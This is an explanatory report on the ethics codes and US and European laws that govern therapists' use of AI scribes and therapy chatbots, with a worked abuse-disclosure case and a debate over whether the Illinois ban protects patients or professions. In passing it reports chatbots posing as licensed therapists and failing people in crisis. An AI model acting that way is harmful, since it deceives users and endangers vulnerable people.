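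A psychologist would have to ask for consent before recording anyone, and ask again if circumstances change. To protect confidentiality, she would have to understand who owns the data a tool collects and which companies handle it. To use an AI tool competently, she would need to review the evidence that it works for her purpose, and she could not let the tool override her judgement.

The draft would also require psychologists to disclose generative AI if it contributed substantively to their work or affected their professional judgement. Declan's therapist, who picked replies from ChatGPT's suggestions during a session, would clearly have had to tell him. Hope's therapist probably would have had to tell her too, because AI had written much of the message about her dog. A therapist who used AI only to correct spelling would not have to disclose it. In 2023, *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating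 AI Into Clinical Practice* similarly advised psychiatrists to be open with patients about AI, particularly when it acts in a "human" capacity.

The duties that come with delegating work are harder to apply to software. A therapist who delegates work to an assistant must choose someone competent and check that he does it properly. She can look at his qualifications and ask how he reached a conclusion. With a chatbot, she can check little except the output, since most developers do not publish what they trained their models on. Under the draft, she is still responsible for that output, including any findings and recommendations.

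### A scribe and a disclosure of abuse

Suppose a therapist in Chicago wants an AI scribe to draft her notes. One of her clients, a 35-year-old man who has trouble sleeping, tells her in the fourth session that his stepfather abused him in childhood. The stepfather now looks after the client's nine-year-old niece two afternoons a week.

The therapist's duties begin before she records anything. The American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) prompts psychologists to find out whether a company trains its AI on users' data, whether users can delete that data, and how long and where the company keeps it. Without these answers, the therapist cannot tell her client what he would be agreeing to.

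Illinois law then requires the therapist to tell the client in writing that she will use AI and what for, and to get his written consent. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent, and he can withdraw his consent later.

A client may agree to the use of recording software in the first session, when he expects to talk about sleep, and three weeks later describe criminal abuse. If the therapist interrupts him to discuss the software, he may never finish the story, but if she lets the recording run, a company will hold his account in his own words. She can make this easier by telling him at the start that either of them may stop the recording at any time. Otherwise, she can let him finish, then ask before he leaves whether he wants her to delete the recording. She should first check that the company allows her to delete it.

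The recording also affects people who never agreed to it. In her own note, the therapist might write "disclosed childhood abuse by a relative; discussed a child's safety", while a transcript could name both the stepfather and the niece. The draft code limits shared health records to the minimum needed for their purpose, so she should shorten the software's note before other staff can read it.

She also needs to know how the tool fails. Some of the therapists whom Lerhman and colleagues interviewed had seen AI notes mix up speakers. If the note for this session confused who did what, it could make the client look like the abuser. She should read the note while she remembers the conversation well enough to catch such an error.

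The therapist must decide whether to report the stepfather to child protection services. Every US state requires therapists to report suspected child abuse, so she would probably have to report the niece's situation. She should have told the client about this limit on confidentiality, and about the recording, at the outset. Some AI scribes now suggest next steps for a client. A psychologist quoted by the Australian Psychological Society warns that clinicians might start to rely on these suggestions instead of their own judgement. The therapist is still responsible for remembering the niece if the software's summary omits her.

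If the therapist were a trainee, her supervisor would share responsibility for the case. The supervisor would also need to know that software had drafted the note, because supervisors use notes partly to find out what a trainee noticed.

If the client had typed the same story into ChatGPT, perhaps nobody with a duty to report would have learned about the niece. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists this duty among the differences between a licensed provider and a chatbot. Although some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it will not report anything, telling one about the niece would not have made her safer.

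### Which rules bind therapists

The association's main guidance on psychologists' own use of AI is *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), which its Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee developed. The guidance stresses patient safety, privacy, equity and competence, and encourages psychologists to take part in debates about AI policy. It is not binding, but a licensing board could consult it when judging what a careful psychologist would have done.

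The association's November 2025 advisory covers tools that clients use, but not scribes or other tools for clinicians. It recommends that chatbots and wellness apps not replace a qualified provider, though they may support ongoing therapy. This advice is for clients who might replace their therapist with a chatbot and does not cover clinics that do the same with their staff therapists.

Some of the advisory's recommendations can conflict in practice. It recommends that developers limit a chatbot's memory so that users are less likely to feel they have a continuing relationship with it. It also recommends that clients' use of chatbots fit their treatment plans. But if a man with OCD is using a chatbot that doesn't remember past conversations, and his treatment plan calls for it not to reassure him, he would have to repeat that request each time.

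American counsellors are waiting for new rules. The American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counsellors to get permission to record sessions and to be competent in any technology they use, but it predates generative AI. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) reports that reviewers found gaps on AI and recommended separate guidelines for some areas. If AI is covered mainly in guidelines rather than in the code, counsellors will have more detailed advice but face fewer consequences for ignoring it. The association's existing recommendations on AI are also only advisory.

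Few counsellors seem to have tried to influence the new code. In *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), PCA complained that only 80 people had engaged with the draft by the time of the association's conference. More than nine times as many answered its survey about AI. On its *ACA Code of Ethics* page, the American Counseling Association promised the final version for autumn 2026.

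The National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics, last revised substantially in 2021, does not mention AI by name, but its rules on technology still apply. Social workers need clients' consent to record them, and need the skills to use the technology they choose. Unusually for an ethics code, it also allows social workers to join unions and take organised action to improve services and working conditions. Social workers could therefore strike over AI, as Kaiser's therapists did, without breaking the code, but it does not limit what their employers may automate.

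In Britain, BACP's 2026 framework binds members and makes them responsible for decisions they base on an AI tool's advice. In Germany, regional chambers regulate psychotherapists. Under the chambers' national model code, psychotherapists should treat patients in personal contact and may use video and other media under certain conditions. The chambers wrote this rule with online sessions in mind, but it would be hard to reconcile with treatment by a digital twin.

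Job replacement comes up most directly in an article by a working group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association. The group's first principle is that AI should augment people and not replace them, whether they are practising psychologists, supervisors, educators or researchers. The article is not the association's policy, and most psychologists do not decide what their employers buy.

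| Text | Force | What it adds on AI | Limit on replacing therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, current code | Binds members, and others where boards adopt it | Nothing specific; older duties apply | None |
| American Psychological Association, draft code | None until adopted | Disclosure of generative AI, responsibility for its output | None in the technology section |
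| American Psychological Association, practice guidance | Advice | Safety, privacy, equity and competence | None on employers |
| American Psychological Association, advisory | Advice | Risks of chatbots that clients use | Clients should not replace a provider with a chatbot |
| American Counseling Association, 2014 code | Binds members | Nothing specific; older duties apply | None |
| National Association of Social Workers, code | Binds members | Nothing specific; rules on technology apply | None, but permits union action |
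| BACP, 2026 framework | Binds members | Responsibility for decisions based on AI advice | None on employers |
| Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, principles | Advice | AI should extend professionals' reach | AI should not substitute for professionals |

The codes do little to protect therapists' jobs because they govern how a therapist treats her clients. She can refuse to lend her name to a digital twin, but an insurer that stops paying for her sessions and offers a chatbot instead has not broken her code, and only a law or a contract could stop it.

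### Illinois reserves therapy for people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, is the most restrictive of these American laws. Nobody may provide or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

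The Act permits the use of AI for most supporting work, such as scheduling appointments, processing insurance claims, preparing therapy notes and looking for trends in anonymised data, as long as the professional takes full responsibility. It requires written consent only when the professional records or transcribes a session, for example with an AI scribe. A therapist who types her own recollections into ChatGPT to produce a note does not need this consent, but she must still keep the client's information confidential.

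Treatment planning, the most common use of AI in the survey by Blease and colleagues, is also legal in Illinois if the professional reviews and approves the plan. Using AI to detect emotions is illegal even if the professional reviews the result. An AI scribe can therefore write down that a client said he felt hopeless, but the therapist should switch off any feature that infers hopelessness from his voice.

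A digital twin that advises clients between sessions would break the law, even if the therapist had carefully approved it. Simulated clients for trainees should be legal, since no real client is involved. The legality of triage is less certain, because the Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes interactions intended to diagnose someone. A chatbot that asks new patients about their symptoms could therefore fall under the Act, but one that only books appointments would not.

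The Illinois law's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and certain psychiatric nurses, but its final catch-all category excludes physicians. Read literally, this would stop psychiatrists from providing therapy in Illinois at all. Legislators more likely meant to exempt physicians from the restrictions on AI, but the text does not clearly do so.

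It is also unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Its definition of therapy includes any service provided to "improve an individual's mental health", which might describe a chatbot's reply to a grieving user. But the Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. So a company has a good defence if it never advertises its general-purpose chatbot as a therapist, whatever people use the chatbot for.

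The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify how to count violations. A single fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but if the department counted each conversation as a violation, a thousand conversations could cost a company $10 million.

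### Nevada, Utah, California and after

Nevada passed a similar law, AB 406, two months before the Illinois Act took effect. It bans companies from offering AI that they have specifically programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, and from claiming that their AI can do it. Therapists may not use AI in direct care but may use it for administrative tasks if they check the results. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists. This rule comes closer than most to protecting particular jobs, although a school could still leave a counsellor's post empty.

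Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. Under HB 452 (2025), a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, after a week without use, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' identifiable health information or include undisclosed advertisements in conversations. The law covers a generative chatbot if its maker presents it as therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy. A Utah insurer could legally offer its members a chatbot in place of a therapist, provided it disclosed that the chatbot was AI.

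California has mainly acted against deception. AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits any AI product from implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice, so a general-purpose chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed psychologist could break the law. A second law, SB 243, covers "companion" chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Some general-purpose chatbots may fit this definition. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue.

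In 2026, Tennessee banned companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, and Washington passed a law on companion chatbots that takes effect in January 2027. Neither law reserves therapy for licensed people, as Illinois's law does.

| Law | What it forbids | AI in supporting work | Penalty | Reach over general-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts; therapeutic communication by AI | Allowed; written consent if the therapist records or transcribes a session | Up to $10,000 per violation | Probably only if a company offers them as therapy |
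| Nevada AB 406, 2025 | AI programmed to provide mental health care; claims that AI can provide it; AI in direct care | Administrative tasks, with review | Up to $15,000 | Mainly if a company claims they provide care |
| Utah HB 452, 2025 | Undisclosed AI, hidden advertising and sale of health data by therapy chatbots | Not restricted | Up to $2,500 per violation | Only if people would reasonably take them for therapy |
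| California AB 489, in force 2026 | AI that implies a licensed human is giving care or advice | Not restricted | Action by licensing boards | Yes, if they imply this |
| California SB 243, in force 2026 | Companion chatbots without safeguards such as a suicide procedure | Not restricted | Lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation | Possibly, if they act as companions |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Not restricted | Action under consumer protection law | Yes, if a company advertises them this way |

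The European Union's AI Act also relies more on disclosure. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious. The Act restricts emotion recognition less than Illinois does in therapy. It bans the technology in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere generally requires anyone using it to tell the people it is used on. European data protection law gives health information special protection, so a therapist who pastes a client's history into ChatGPT may break the law even if she never records a session.

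None of the American laws in the table requires an insurer to pay for a human therapist or a clinic to keep its staff. Illinois comes closest, because a clinic there cannot replace a therapist's sessions with a chatbot and present them as therapy. But the clinic can still use AI scribes to manage with fewer therapists, because the law allows AI to write notes as supporting work.

### Protecting patients or a market

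Supporters of the Illinois law present it as consumer protection. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compares seeking mental health help from a chatbot to having severe stomach pain and getting a diagnosis from someone pretending to be a doctor. The comparison works well for chatbots that pose as professionals, but less well for apps openly presented as AI, because their users know that no doctor is there.

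Critics can point out that groups representing health and social care workers supported the rules. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers publicly supported the state's law, which reserves paid work for the chapter's members, among others. The sponsors of California's AB 489 were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and the state council of the Service Employees International Union, which represents health care workers. Staff at the California Board of Psychology (2025), a board made up mostly of psychologists, recommended supporting the bill if legislators extended it to reports and assessments, and the final law covers both.

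The American Psychological Association has lobbied in Washington. It acted against chatbots posing as therapists partly because they had become so realistic, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, feared that people would be harmed and would misunderstand what good psychological care is. In September 2025, Prinstein spoke for the association, which has more than 173,000 members and affiliates, when he told a Senate subcommittee about the dangers to young people (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). In its advisory, the association asks for a law to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

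But in its other testimony that month, the American Psychological Association (2025) argued to a House subcommittee that AI could expand access to treatment and reduce the paperwork that burns out clinicians. The association has not asked Congress to keep AI out of mental health care.

Licensed professions have used safety rules to exclude competitors before. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, which dentists offered at higher prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board is not automatically immune from antitrust law. The case shows why a profession's statements about safety deserve scrutiny when it would gain from the rule. It does not make the Illinois Act unlawful, because it concerned a board's orders and not a statute.

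One way to separate the two motives is to look at whom a rule restricts. A ban on fake credentials protects patients without restricting honest companies. The Illinois ban restricts honest companies too. Even if trials showed that a chatbot was safe and effective, a company could not offer it to the public in Illinois as therapy unless a licensed professional conducted the treatment. A law meant only to ensure safety would probably include a way for a program to earn approval.

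The Act's exceptions also support the critics' case. It allows clergy to counsel people and those with experience of mental illness to support others, although neither group needs clinical training. A defender could reply that these helpers are human and do not present their help as clinical treatment. That distinction is reasonable for advertising, but it makes the case for the ban depend more on honesty about the service than on its quality.

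Other features of the Act fit poorly with a plan to protect therapists' income. It allows AI scribes despite their possible effect on jobs. It also probably doesn't restrict ChatGPT, although far more people use it than any therapy app. Many therapists had waiting lists when the Act passed, so they had little to gain immediately from excluding chatbots. They might still want to exclude them before insurers began paying for them.

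Because of that gap, the law is more likely to keep people in Illinois who want to talk to AI about their depression from using a chatbot built for that purpose than from using one that wasn't. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in the state who tried to download Ash, a therapy chatbot from the company Slingshot, received a message urging them to email their legislators. In it, Slingshot complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot has a commercial interest in the matter, and its complaint does not show that Ash is safe.

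The patient-protection case is strongest for people in danger, whom chatbots can fail badly, as the test question about bridges and Tessa's diet advice showed. A legislature doesn't need a precise estimate of how often this happens before it acts. But Illinois could have required crisis procedures and human oversight instead of a licensed professional in every treatment. There is little evidence that a full ban adds protection, because nobody has compared outcomes for distressed people in Illinois with those in states that allow AI therapy.

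The same rule can benefit both patients and therapists, and the people who lobbied for these laws may have sincerely wanted to help both. A review date would make the Illinois law easier to defend. Legislators could then relax the ban for mild conditions if good trials supported the change, and therapists who objected would have to base their arguments on the trial results.

### The association's AI centre

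The American Psychological Association also has ties to the companies whose products it criticises. In December 2026, a notice on pages of its website such as *Editorial Fellow* listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the leading general-purpose chatbots, and Microsoft also sells AI assistants.

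The notice describes the centre's work as bringing psychological science to the decisions that shape AI. It omits the funding amounts and any explanation of how the centre will stay independent. Psychologists would need to know whether the companies help choose its research topics, see results before publication or sit on its governing body. Four competing sponsors may each have less influence than a single sponsor would, but all four would benefit from lighter regulation of chatbots.

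The companies' support complicates the charge that the American Psychological Association (APA) wants to protect psychologists' market. An association that cared only about keeping AI out of therapy would probably not seek help from AI companies. The APA may instead believe that it cannot stop AI from spreading, and want psychologists to be paid to advise on it. Its advisory recommends that developers involve psychologists in designing safety features. The APA also runs APA Labs, a unit that works to base new mental health technology on psychological principles.

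Working with developers could make chatbots safer, since few other organisations know as much as the association about how people in distress behave. It could also make the association more reluctant to criticise those developers. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes plans for joint resources that would help clinicians and school psychologists to recognise overreliance on AI and intervene. A psychologist worried about a teenager's attachment to ChatGPT may therefore use guidance that OpenAI helped to produce.
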